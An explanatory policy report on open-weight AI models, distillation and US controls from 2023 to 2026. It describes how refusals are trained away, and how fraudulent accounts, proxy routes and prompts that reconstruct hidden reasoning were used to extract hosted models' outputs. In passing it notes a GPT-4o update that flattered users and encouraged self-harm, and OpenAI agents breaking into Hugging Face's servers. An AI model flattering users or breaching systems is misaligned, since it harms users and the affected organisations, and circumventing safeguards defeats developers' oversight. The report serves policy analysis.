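# Can Controls on Frontier AI Models Be Extended to Open-Weight Models Without Ending Their Legitimate Use?

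## Hosted models, open weights and distillation

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. Some developers keep such a model on servers that they or a partner control, and users reach it through an app or a programming interface (API). Others publish the model itself for anyone to download. Keeping the model lets a developer decide who uses it and for what, while publishing it gives up most of that control. Since 2023, governments, laboratories and researchers have argued over how much of that control anyone could recover. The argument intensified in 2026. *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) recounts how American companies and officials began that year to describe the training of Chinese models on American models' outputs as a serious threat.

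### Weights and who holds them

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, often many billions of them. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open-source software, divides an AI model into three parts: the architecture (the layout of the calculations), the weights, and the code that runs them. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, and the weights are the result. Anyone with a copy of the weights and powerful enough computers can run the model without the developer.

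The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., 2026) arranges the ways of releasing a model on a scale. The scale starts with models that no outsider can use, followed by models that users reach only through an application, such as the image generator Midjourney, and then models that other software can call through an API, such as Anthropic's Claude. Some APIs also let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples. All of these are hosted models. Open-weight models, such as Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1, come after them on the scale, and anyone can download, run and modify their weights.

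"Open-weight" and "open source" mean different things, although people often use them interchangeably. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, anyone must be free to use, study, modify and share an open-source AI system for any purpose. The developer must also publish the training code and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Most downloadable models don't meet this definition. Meta's licence for Llama, for example, restricts use, and Meta published the code for running the model but not the code for training it. News reports tend to use a looser definition. CBS News, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, considers only whether the source code is public, and on that basis describes the Chinese model Kimi as both open-weight and open source. The difference matters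 a good deal to a scientist who wants to reproduce a model, but much less for control, because the weights and ordinary software are enough to run a model and alter it.

### How distillation works

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. The standard form comes from Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, who wanted to squeeze a large and slow model into one that was cheap to run. Their models sorted images or sounds into classes. Such a model gives each class i a raw score zᵢ and converts the scores into probabilities:

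qᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

T is the "temperature", normally 1. A higher value flattens the probabilities, so that the unlikely classes become visible. The student trains on a weighted sum of two errors:

Loss = λ · T² · (−Σᵢ pᵢ log qᵢ) + (1 − λ) · (−log q_correct)

In the first term, pᵢ and qᵢ are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at the same high temperature, and the term is smallest when they match. The second term, computed at temperature 1, is the ordinary penalty for giving the correct label too little probability. Hinton and colleagues got their best results by weighting the second term considerably less than the first. The factor T² keeps the first term's influence on training from shrinking as the temperature rises.

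In an invented example, a teacher model given a photograph of a BMW scores "BMW" at 10, "garbage truck" at 4 and "carrot" at 0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are 99.75%, 0.25% and 0.005%, which is hardly more informative than the label alone. At temperature 5 they are about 70%, 21% and 9%, and the student can learn that a BMW looks more like a garbage truck than a carrot. If a student gets the BMW's probability right but swaps the other two, training on the correct label alone does not penalise the swap. Measured against the teacher's softened probabilities, the student's error rises from 0.80 to 0.89 (before the T² factor), so training pushes it towards the teacher's ordering.

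Distillation can make a small model much more accurate. On a standard test of handwritten digits, Hinton and colleagues' large network made 67 errors, while a smaller one trained in the normal way made 146. The same small network made only 74 when it also learned to match the large one's probabilities. They then removed every 3 from the small network's training data. After they adjusted a single bias term, it still recognised 98.6% of the 3s in the test. A small model can evidently learn about one kind of example from a large model's outputs on others.

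Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the same loss applies at each position, over the whole vocabulary. Song and Zheng (2026) set out this version in *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models*. It requires the teacher's probabilities. Anyone who holds the teacher's weights can compute them, but hosted models generally return only text. Nathan Lambert, who builds open models at the research institute Ai2, therefore argues in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* that the 2015 method is not possible through an API, and that most of what people now call distillation is better described as training on synthetic data. The student sees a prompt and the teacher's written response, and it learns to predict that response token by token:

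Loss = −Σₜ log π(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁)

Here x is the prompt, yₜ is the token the teacher generated at position t, and π is the probability the student assigned to it.

The teacher's text may be a plain answer or a reasoning trace, the intermediate text that a model produces before its answer. Traces are especially valuable because they show the student how to work through a problem. According to TheSequence's *The Trace Is the Teacher* (2026), in January 2025 DeepSeek had its R1 model write about 800,000 worked solutions, filtered them for correctness and readability, and fine-tuned several smaller Qwen and Llama models on them, using no other technique. Researchers do the same with teachers that others have published. For *Compress-Distill*, Griot, Scotti and Abraham (2026) collected about 283,000 correct traces from each of two open-weight models, one from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from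 OpenAI. Companies that host models often hide the traces, and Lambert suspects they do so partly to prevent others from training on them.

A third option is to use the teacher as a judge. The student writes its own attempts, the teacher grades or corrects them, and the student learns from the feedback. A student that copies finished solutions gets no help when it makes a mistake the teacher would never have made. In Song and Zheng's example, once the student takes a wrong step in a mathematical problem, the teacher's original solution no longer shows how to continue. This too can work with a teacher that returns only text, as *Rethinking Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes.

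None of these techniques is improper in itself. Anthropic, which has a commercial interest in stopping competitors from distilling Claude, calls distillation widely used and legitimate in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026). Distillation becomes unauthorized when it breaks the teacher model's terms of service or relies on deception, such as false accounts. It can also be hard to say which models count as distilled. In Interconnects' *The distillation panic*, Lambert imagines a developer who uses a GPT model to make data for a small tool that converts PDFs into clean text, runs the tool on many documents, and trains a new model from scratch on the output. Any rule aimed at "distilled models" would need to specify whether the new model counts as distilled from GPT.

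### What a host can do

The host of a model can check who its users are, exclude regions, monitor and block requests, update the model and withdraw it. These powers all depend on every request passing through computers the host controls. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why requests no longer have to do so once the weights are published.

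Companies that host a model can restrict access by identity and location. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China or to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, and it has tightened its checks on the educational, research and start-up accounts that fraudsters most often exploited. Users of an open-weight model need not have an account. A platform might check the first person who downloads the weights, but that person can pass them to anyone.

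Monitoring and blocking also depend on hosting. A host can filter what users send and what the model returns, and it can look for patterns across many accounts that no single request would reveal. When the model runs on a user's own machine, the developer sees none of this activity. Developers can publish their filters alongside the weights, which helps honest users, but the filters are separate programs and anyone can run the model without them. Refusals trained into the weights are included in the download, but users can remove them with further training, which researchers are still trying to make harder.

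Perhaps the clearest thing a developer loses by releasing a model's weights is the power to correct a mistake. In April 2025 OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o. Outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the old version. Casper and colleagues contrast this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when they wrote. OpenAI could publish a better version of that model, but it could not make anyone adopt it or delete the old one.

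A host has only partial control over how its model is used. Resellers open new accounts as fast as the host closes old ones, and customers who fine-tune a hosted model can sometimes override its safeguards. Publishing the weights still gives up that partial control.

### Where control remains possible

Other people handle a model before and after its developer publishes it, and each of them offers a place to intervene.

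The earliest point of control is the teacher model's API. If the developer of an open-weight model depends on a hosted teacher, the teacher's host can try to block the developer's access. This can only affect future models, and it does nothing if the teacher is itself open-weight. Lambert thinks a complete block is close to impossible as long as companies sell API access at all.

Chips and cloud computing are another. Anthropic, which supports export controls on chips, argues that scarce chips limit both ordinary training and the scale of illicit distillation. Lambert agrees that limits on chip sales would bite harder than limits on distillation, but he also points out that laboratories short of chips turn to other companies' APIs as a substitute, so the one control may increase the demand for what the other is trying to stop. Chips also affect who can use a model after release. Tse, Galeev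 and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, observe that the largest open-weight models take substantial computing power and expertise to run and fine-tune, which concentrates the risk of misuse among well-resourced actors. They add an important qualification: one capable team can strip the safeguards and publish the altered model for everybody else. (Some of these writers work at Z.AI, a Chinese company that publishes open weights and so has a stake in how governments treat them.)

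Before releasing a model's weights, a developer can still filter dangerous material out of the training data, test the model, and open access in stages. Tse and colleagues offer Z.AI's GLM-5.3 as an example. Vetted security partners tried the model in controlled settings, wider access and an API followed, and Z.AI published the full weights only after completing its safety evaluations. This is the company's own account, but it shows that a developer can host a model for a period and publish its weights later.

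After release, control shifts to platforms. Sites such as Hugging Face, GitHub and ModelScope distribute weights, and they can ask for identification or take a model down. Other businesses run open-weight models as a paid service and have a host's powers over their customers. Removing a model from a major site deters many casual users, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, but a determined user can find a copy elsewhere. Tse and colleagues also warn that the conditions on an original model often don't carry over when someone uploads a modified version.

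The last point at which controls can apply is the user. A government can punish harmful use, or forbid certain organisations to use certain models, wherever the copy came from. In principle these rules cover even a file on a private computer, but the authorities have to discover a violation before they can act on it. It also remains unclear who should be responsible for the harm when one person modifies a model and another misuses it.

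### Legitimate use and three tests for a control

Many lawful users want open weights for the same reason that control is difficult, which is that they hold the model themselves. Their uses fall into five kinds:

- Private deployment. Organisations run the model on their own machines when sensitive data must not leave the premises, or where the internet connection is unreliable.
- Adaptation to one's own data. Developers fine-tune models for minority languages, legal drafting or medical notes. Some hosts sell fine-tuning too, but on their terms and for as long as they choose.
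- Research on a model's internals. Some work on how models reach their outputs requires direct access to the weights. Casper and colleagues credit the release of DeepSeek R1 with making independent safety research possible on a model near the frontier.
- Defensive security work. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers in 2026, CBS News reports, the safeguards on hosted models such as Claude Opus blocked the company's attempts at reverse engineering because they mistook them for an attack. Hugging Face used open-weight models to help with the investigation.
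- Lawful use as a teacher or base model. The American laboratory Thinking Machines began the fine-tuning of its model Inkling with data from Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.5. The venture investor Sequoia Capital points out in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that this was legal, while the equivalent use of GPT or Claude outputs is prohibited.

Whether a given control can extend to open weights without ending these uses depends on three questions.

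1. Does it reach the copies and users that carry the risk? *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats the misuse of open-weight models as a shared international problem, because the risks cross borders and nobody can reverse a release. A national ban on downloads may bind law-abiding companies at home and leave an attacker abroad with a working copy.
2. Do the five uses stay lawful and practicable? The second word matters as much as the first. Lambert does not expect any legislature to ban open models outright. He worries about legal grey areas and paperwork that a large company could absorb and a small contributor could not.
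3. Can a developer who publishes weights comply at all? It can test a model before release and document what it found. It cannot monitor every user or recall every copy, so a law that demanded either would amount to a ban on publication, whatever the law was called.

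## Open weights in the first controls, 2023 to 2025

Before 2026, most of the debate about open weights was about what people might do with a downloaded model, and distillation was rarely discussed. Researchers disagreed about how to measure the danger, a federal agency advised against restrictions, and California's legislature passed a bill that many open-weight developers feared. The US Commerce Department then wrote the first export control on model weights, which exempted published weights.

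### The case for holding back

In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, published in September 2023, Elizabeth Seger and colleagues argued that some models likely to appear soon would be too dangerous to publish, at least at first, though they did not object to open release in general. Besides the familiar problems that users can remove a model's refusals and developers cannot recall released weights, they worried that users could train a model further in a dangerous skill.

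Seger and colleagues doubted that AI models become safer when many people can inspect and repair them, as defenders of open release often say of open-source software, because a dangerous ability in a model is harder to fix than a bug in code. They therefore recommended other ways to gain some of the benefits of openness, such as staged release, deeper access for vetted researchers and payments to outsiders who find flaws. They also wanted governments to enforce safety measures where the stakes were high enough.

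Some developers have since voluntarily adopted part of this advice. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 closely resembles what Seger and colleagues proposed. But their proposal depends on someone deciding when a model is too dangerous to publish, which requires a baseline for comparison.

### Marginal risk, step by step

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues offered such a baseline in February 2024, in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. They argued that the relevant quantity is marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what other models, the internet and existing tools already make possible. Their framework has six steps. One of the misuses they examined was the automated search for flaws in software, and the steps apply to it roughly like this:

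1. Identify the threat. A criminal of moderate skill downloads a model and has it search widely used software for flaws that nobody has patched.
2. Establish the existing risk. Criminals already had automated tools for this, such as fuzzers, which feed a program malformed inputs until it crashes.
3. Establish the existing defences. Software companies run fuzzers on their own code, pay outsiders for reports of flaws, and issue patches.
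4. Look for evidence of marginal risk. The comparison is between what the criminal achieves with the open model and what the same person achieves with fuzzers, a search engine or a hosted model.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond to the new risk. They can run the same model on their own code first, although organisations that are slow to patch stay exposed.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions. A reassuring answer assumes that models remain fairly weak at this task and that defenders adopt them as quickly as attackers do.

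Kapoor and colleagues concluded that the marginal risk from this misuse was low at the time. For sexual images of real people made without their consent, however, they judged that open image models already added considerable risk and that good defences would be hard to find. They also found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of the steps, often the comparison with existing tools.

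The conclusion about software flaws has held up poorly because it depended on models being weak. By June 2026, the Commerce Department was worried enough about cyberattacks to put export controls on two of Anthropic's hosted models (Reddie, 2026, *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*). The fifth step has held up better. Hugging Face used open-weight models to investigate the break-in at its own servers, which is the kind of defensive benefit that step is meant to capture. Neither episode measures the marginal risk of a particular open-weight model, which requires a direct comparison.

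The framework also has a weakness that better evidence would not fix. Each published model becomes part of the baseline for the next, so a series of releases could add a lot of risk in total while each adds too little for an assessor to object.

### Monitoring instead of restriction

President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI directed the Commerce Department to study powerful models with widely available weights. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the department's adviser on telecommunications and internet policy, published the resulting report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, in July 2024. "Dual-use" means that the models have civilian uses but can also cause serious harm.

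NTIA adopted the marginal-risk approach and relied on existing research and the public comments it had invited, without running a large experiment of its own. It acknowledged that "quantifying the marginal risks and benefits is extremely difficult," as quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024). NTIA found too little evidence either to justify restrictions or to rule them out permanently. It added that a ban would make the missing evidence harder to gather, because researchers would lose access to the models they needed to study.

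It therefore advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it, and act if the evidence called for action. The Benton Institute's summary, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, lists what evaluation would involve: benchmarks and definitions, expert staff, and a measurement of how long open models take to acquire abilities that leading closed models already have. That lag determines how long officials can study a dangerous ability in a hosted model before anyone can download a model that has it. If the lag is a few weeks rather than a year, officials will have little evidence before the open release, and a restriction will come too late for that model.

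NTIA said the government should keep the option of limiting a class of weights if it found that the risks of making them widely available sufficiently outweighed the benefits. NTIA set no numerical threshold, which leaves a future administration a lot of room to decide what counts as "sufficiently."

Later events gave some support to both sides. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) reports mixed evidence on the lag: DeepSeek narrowed the gap, while Meta's Llama 4 fell short of expectations. In July 2025, five of the ten most downloaded text-generation models on Hugging Face were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old, so new releases were spreading quickly. The same paper notes that few studies had measured the economic benefit of open-weight models, so the benefit side of NTIA's balance was still largely guesswork. The government took up some of the monitoring. President Trump revoked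 Biden's order in January 2025, but the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) kept testing models and published an evaluation of several DeepSeek models that September.

### SB 1047 and other people's copies

California came closest to putting legal duties on developers who publish weights. Senator Scott Wiener's bill, SB 1047, passed the state legislature in August 2024 and covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million to train. Developers of these models would have had to write a safety plan, test for "critical harms" such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure, and take reasonable care to prevent them.

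The hard part was handling modified copies. Under the final text, someone who fine-tuned a covered model using at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations and more than $10 million became the developer of a new covered model, with the duties that carried. Otherwise, the copy counted as a derivative of the original, and the original developer's duty of care extended to it. If a company spent $200 million on a model and published the weights, a stranger spent $50,000 removing the refusals, and a third person used the result to attack a power grid, a court would have asked whether the company had taken reasonable care before release to prevent that kind of harm.

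Open-weight developers objected that they could not foresee or supervise what strangers did with copies of their models. Supporters could answer that the bill required reasonable care, not a guarantee, and that by 2024 it was well known that refusals could be trained away. The bill also excluded harms from information that an ordinary person could readily find elsewhere, which is a limited form of marginal-risk test. The objection still had force, because a developer who tested a model, found that cheap fine-tuning made it dangerous, and had no way to prevent this could not safely have published the weights. The bill's supporters considered that the right result, but for a company whose business depended on publishing, it could amount to a ban above a certain level of capability.

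The shutdown duty caused at least as much alarm, with less reason by the end. The bill required developers to be able to shut a covered model down completely, and early wording left it unclear whether this extended to copies in other people's hands. Amendments limited the duty to models and derivatives that the developer itself controlled, which a publisher of weights could comply with. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, still argued in *Fortune* that August that a "kill switch" would make programmers reluctant to build on open models. (Li's own AI start-up had money from Andreessen Horowitz, an investment firm that opposed the bill.)

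Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He said that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give false reassurance, because smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. This objection had little to do with open weights. A year later he signed SB 53, a narrower law that requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. It omits SB 1047's shutdown duty and its duty of care over derivatives.

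### Control number 4E091

The federal government took a different approach. In the last week of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually known as the AI Diffusion Rule. Most of its 41 pages concern the sale of advanced chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the list of controlled items, covering the weights of any AI model trained with 10²⁶ or more operations.

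The bureau chose computing power because it tracks a model's abilities reasonably well and a developer knows the figure in advance. The rule even includes a method of counting. For a simple network with N weights and D training examples, each example takes about 2N operations to run forward through the network and 4N to work backward and adjust the weights, so that:

Training operations ≈ 6 × N × D

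Fine-tuning counts towards the total as well. The bureau acknowledged that better measures of ability might come along and promised to consider them.

Sending weights above the threshold to any country would have required a licence. Companies based in the United States or in 18 partner countries and territories, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, could receive them without one if they met certain security conditions. For nearly everyone else, officials would presume refusal. The bureau justified this strictness by arguing that a single theft could give a terrorist group permanent use of the model, and that once one copy had leaked it would be difficult to stop others. The control also covered models trained abroad on chips that fall under American export law. It placed no new limits on using a model through an API.

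The first controls exempted published weights. Note 1 to the entry refers to the published exclusion, an older provision that keeps technology and software made public without restriction outside export control. The White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) added that the new rule would not inhibit the publication of open weights "in any way".

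The Bureau of Industry and Security had other reasons for the exemption besides the older rule. It knew of no open-weight model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and it assessed the best open models as weaker than the best closed ones. It also judged that the benefits of publication outweighed the risks "for now", citing small groups that research safety and defences against cyberattack, and small companies that had built many of the leading translation applications on open weights. Reddie, a public policy researcher at Berkeley, gives a more practical explanation, that nobody can contain a model's distribution after publication. That problem would remain even if new evidence of danger changed the bureau's judgement.

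One technical note addressed distillation, which later became a subject of argument. A developer might train a small model, the student, on the outputs of a much larger one, the teacher, and report only the student's operations. If more than a tenth of the student's training operations involved unpublished data from a single teacher, the bureau required the developer to add the operations spent generating that data. If the teacher's weights were also unpublished, the developer had to add the operations spent training the teacher. A student trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations on the outputs of a private teacher trained with 9 × 10²⁵ would therefore count as at least 1.2 × 10²⁶, and 4E091 would cover it. If the developer published the student's weights, the exemption applied whatever the total.

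### Two models with equal compute

Suppose two American companies each train a model with 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The first keeps model A closed, and the second puts the weights of model B on a public website. The rule as written would apply to them as follows.

| What happens | Closed model A | Published model B |
|---|---|---|
| A company based in Japan receives the weights | No licence, if it meets the security conditions | No licence |
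| A company based in Brazil receives the weights | Licence required, refusal presumed | No licence |
| A company based in China receives the weights | Licence required, refusal presumed | No licence |
| A customer in Brazil uses the model through an API | No new restriction | No new restriction |

It seems odd that the first company needs permission to place one guarded copy in a Brazilian data centre, while the second can give everyone in the world an equally capable model without asking. The bureau's answer was that no model like B yet existed. The exemption was easy to defend while published models stayed well behind, but would have become harder to defend as they caught up.

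Publishing B would also have loosened the control on closed models. Note 2 exempts any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the most advanced published model. If B holds that position and matching it takes 2 × 10²⁶ operations, a third company's closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ no longer needs a licence. The bureau reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a model weaker than one they could download. Model A stays under control, since 2 × 10²⁶ is not fewer than 2 × 10²⁶, even if A turns out to be the weaker of the two. (The introduction to the rule describes this exemption in terms of how powerful a model is, but the note itself counts operations.)

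This provision wrote the moving baseline of marginal risk into regulation. It made no practical difference in January 2025, because the largest well-known open model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, had taken about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to train by Meta's account, and closed models at that level were already below the threshold. Over time, however, the world's most capable open-weight developer, which might well be Chinese, would have determined how much of the American control on closed weights remained.

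The rule also gave an allowance to people who fine-tuned a published model and kept the result private. Note 1 sets it at 2.5 × 10²⁵ additional operations or 25 per cent of the Note 2 figure, whichever is higher. With B published, the allowance is 5 × 10²⁵ operations, far more than ordinary fine-tuning uses. The rule's introduction gives the fixed amount as 2 × 10²⁵. As of July 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's entry for the rule in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, listed no correction.

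### Rescinded or only unenforced?

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Commerce Department announced that it was abandoning the rule, but sources have disagreed since about the legal effect. The heading of the web announcement, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), suggests that the rescission was complete. In the PDF version, however, Commerce had only "initiated" a rescission, as the GAO (the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress) later pointed out. Law firms repeated the ambiguity. Akin Gump's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* treats the rescission as complete in its title, but it also reports that Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler had told officials not to enforce the rule, which would hardly have been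 necessary if the rule were no longer in effect.

Exporters didn't know what to do. Felice Laird, a trade consultant and former Commerce official, told a government advisory committee in June 2025 that she would advise clients to follow the rules as published (Export Compliance Daily, *State of BIS AI Chip Controls Is Incredibly Unclear Industry Officials Say*, 2025).

That November, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO whether the announcement was a rule that Commerce should have submitted to Congress. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet a final action, because Commerce had not taken the steps needed to repeal the rule. However, it found that the instruction not to enforce the rule, which Commerce had not sent to Congress, did count as a rule under the Congressional Review Act, which requires agencies to send new rules to Congress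 before they take effect.

The bureau came close to issuing a formal replacement in early 2026. It sent a final rule called "AI Action Plan Implementation" to the White House for review on 26 February and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). The rule's regulatory agenda entry referred to rescinding "portions" of the 2025 changes, so the rule might not have removed 4E091 even if issued.

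In mid-2026, the rule remained in the Code of Federal Regulations, but the government did not enforce it. Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls* (2026) describes it this way, and Reddie says the same of 4E091 in particular. Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* warns that the pause covers only the newer requirements, and that exporters must still obey older chip controls on companies headquartered in China. Uncertainty about enforcement made little difference to developers who publish weights, because the rule exempted published weights.

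### DeepSeek R1, the Hawley bill and the AI Action Plan

DeepSeek published the weights of its reasoning model R1 on 20 January 2025, five days after the rule appeared in the Federal Register. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched OpenAI's o1, whose full version was less than two months old. A week later, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in one day as investors wondered whether leading models needed so many chips.

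R1 also exposed a problem with the threshold. DeepSeek built it on an earlier model, V3, which uses about 37 billion of its weights for each token and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The bureau's formula gives 6 × (3.7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.48 × 10¹³), or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is about a thirtieth of the threshold, though it leaves out any failed experiments and the further training that turned V3 into R1. Even without the exemption for published weights, 4E091 would probably not have covered the open-weight model that worried Washington most. The bureau was right that open models used less computing power than the leading closed ones, but it relied too heavily on that as a sign of how far behind they were.

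Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, responded on 29 January with the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act. It would have banned importing AI technology or intellectual property developed in China, exporting American AI technology to China, and conducting joint research with Chinese organisations, with penalties including prison. The bill did not mention open weights, but downloading R1 would plausibly have counted as an import. An American developer who published weights might also have been exporting to China, since published weights cannot practically be kept from Chinese users.

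The bill would have worked poorly as a control on open weights. It had the same weakness as any national ban on downloads, and it would have stopped even Americans who ran R1 on their own machines, where no data went to China. It also applied to models based on where they came from rather than what they could do, so it would have banned a harmless translation model from China but not a dangerous model from France. The bill did not become law in 2025, though the idea of restricting models by country of origin returned the following year.

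The Trump administration moved the other way in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. It treated open-weight models as an asset to academics, organisations with sensitive data, and start-ups that did not want to depend on one supplier. It also had a strategic reason to support them: if the world was going to build on open models, it wanted those models to be American. The plan let developers choose between open and closed release, and proposed to help them by improving access to computing power and encouraging smaller businesses to adopt open models.

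The plan kept NTIA's idea of monitoring. CAISI was to evaluate frontier systems for national security risks and examine Chinese models for censorship and alignment with Communist Party positions. The plan did not specify what the government should do if an open-weight model, American or Chinese, turned out to be dangerous.

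## Distillation becomes a security issue, February to May 2026

In February 2026 the three leading American AI companies accused Chinese laboratories of distilling their hosted models on a large scale. By the end of April, the White House and a House committee had responded with plans to defend closed models and punish the people copying them. The laboratories that Anthropic accused (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax) all publish weights, so a penalty on one of them could also affect people who have only downloaded its models.

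### What Anthropic observed and what it inferred

On 23 February, Anthropic reported that the three laboratories had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. The number of exchanges varied widely among the laboratories.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | Approximate share | Main targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1% | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive questions |
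| Moonshot AI | Over 3.4 million | 21% | Multi-step tasks, tool use, coding, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 79% | Coding and tool use |

Anthropic's servers recorded the accounts, payment methods, IP addresses, prompts and timing. In a typical prompt, the user asked Claude to act as an expert data analyst. That request is harmless in itself, but hundreds of coordinated accounts sent variations of it tens of thousands of times. In some prompts, DeepSeek asked Claude to imagine the reasoning behind a finished answer and write it out, which produces a substitute for a hidden reasoning trace. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

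Anthropic inferred the rest. It identified the laboratories from request metadata, which in Moonshot's case matched the public profiles of senior staff, and it says other companies saw the same actors. The post doesn't include the underlying records, so outsiders can't check either claim. The purpose of the traffic seems fairly clear from its pattern. The count is less certain, because resellers mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers and Anthropic did not explain how it separated them.

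Anthropic's weakest inference is about what the laboratories gained. It claims that their rapid progress depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but its post does not measure any model's improvement. Researchers later tried to measure what distillation transfers. Anthropic also has an interest in the answer because it competes with the laboratories and supports chip export controls. It argues that people who overlook distillation wrongly take Chinese progress as proof that the controls have failed.

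Its main security argument is that distilled models lose their safeguards. A student model learns only from answers to the questions its developer chose to ask. If those questions are about coding, the answers will contain few refusals. The student also lacks Anthropic's separate filters, which stay on the company's servers. It could therefore become more capable without becoming safer, and publishing its weights would put it beyond any government's control.

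This is plausible, but Anthropic says only that it is likely and reports no safety tests of the three laboratories' models. The student's developer can also add its own refusals. For open-weight models, it matters less whether the safeguards carried over, because users can train refusals away wherever they came from. The more important question is whether distillation gave the student a dangerous ability it would otherwise have lacked. Millions of exchanges about coding and tool use might help a model with cyberattacks, but they are much less likely to teach it about pathogens, especially if the teacher refuses to discuss the subject.

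Other companies made accusations similar to Anthropic's. According to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns*, OpenAI told the House Select Committee on China that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect outputs from OpenAI's models and had used disguised third-party routes to get around its restrictions. Google reported similar attempts on Gemini. These accounts make it harder to dismiss Anthropic's as an isolated mistake, although all three companies sell products that compete with the Chinese models.

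### The White House memorandum

On 23 April, Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, issued the memorandum *Adversarial Distillation of American AI Models* (NSTM-4). It stated that the government had information about "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" by foreign entities, mainly in China. According to Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, the memorandum committed the government to sharing intelligence with American AI companies, helping them coordinate their defences, developing best practices with them, and exploring ways to hold foreign actors accountable.

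The memorandum concedes that models made through these campaigns do not match the original's performance. This weakens the comparison with stealing a model's weights, which would give the thief everything the original could do. It also suggests that blocking distillation would slow Chinese open-weight developers rather than stop them. But a cheaper, somewhat weaker model can still take customers from the original and may be capable enough to do harm.

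Kratsios also accepted that legitimate distillation is an essential part of the AI industry and was fairly friendly to open source, according to Fudan University's *America's "Adversarial Distillation" Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026). The memorandum imposed no penalties, although the headline of Associated Press' *Trump administration vows crackdown on Chinese firms 'exploiting' U.S. AI models* (2026) suggested something harsher. Almost immediately afterward, the State Department instructed American diplomats around the world to raise the issue with foreign governments, in a cable that named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, Reuters reported.

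### H.R. 8283

Representative Bill Huizenga, a Michigan Republican, had introduced a bill a week earlier, on 15 April. This was H.R. 8283, the *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026*. It defines a "model extraction attack" as taking a closed model's capabilities without authorization in order to build or improve another model, where the querying does any one of the following:

- gets around access controls, identity checks or regional restrictions;
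- uses fraudulent, misrepresented or unauthorized credentials;
- breaks terms of use that specifically prohibit using the model's outputs to replicate, develop, train or improve another model.

The word "or" joins the items on this list, so a customer can commit an "attack" without deceiving anyone. The bill sets no minimum number of queries. Officials may infer the purpose from the volume and pattern of queries, their focus on particular capabilities, coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. The bill excludes training that complies with the host's terms or has the owner's permission. It protects only closed models with American owners, so distilling an open-weight model is never an attack.

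The bill's penalties target foreigners. Within 180 days of enactment, the government would have to identify the "entities of concern" responsible for attacks and the foreign companies that knowingly supplied them with accounts. It would publish the attackers' names on an AI Model Extraction Attackers List. A committee of officials would vote on adding offenders to the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive specified American goods, software and technology. The President could also use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) to block their property, which would bar Americans from dealing with them. Anyone who violated these sanctions would face IEEPA's penalties, which run to $1 million and 20 years in prison for wilful violations.

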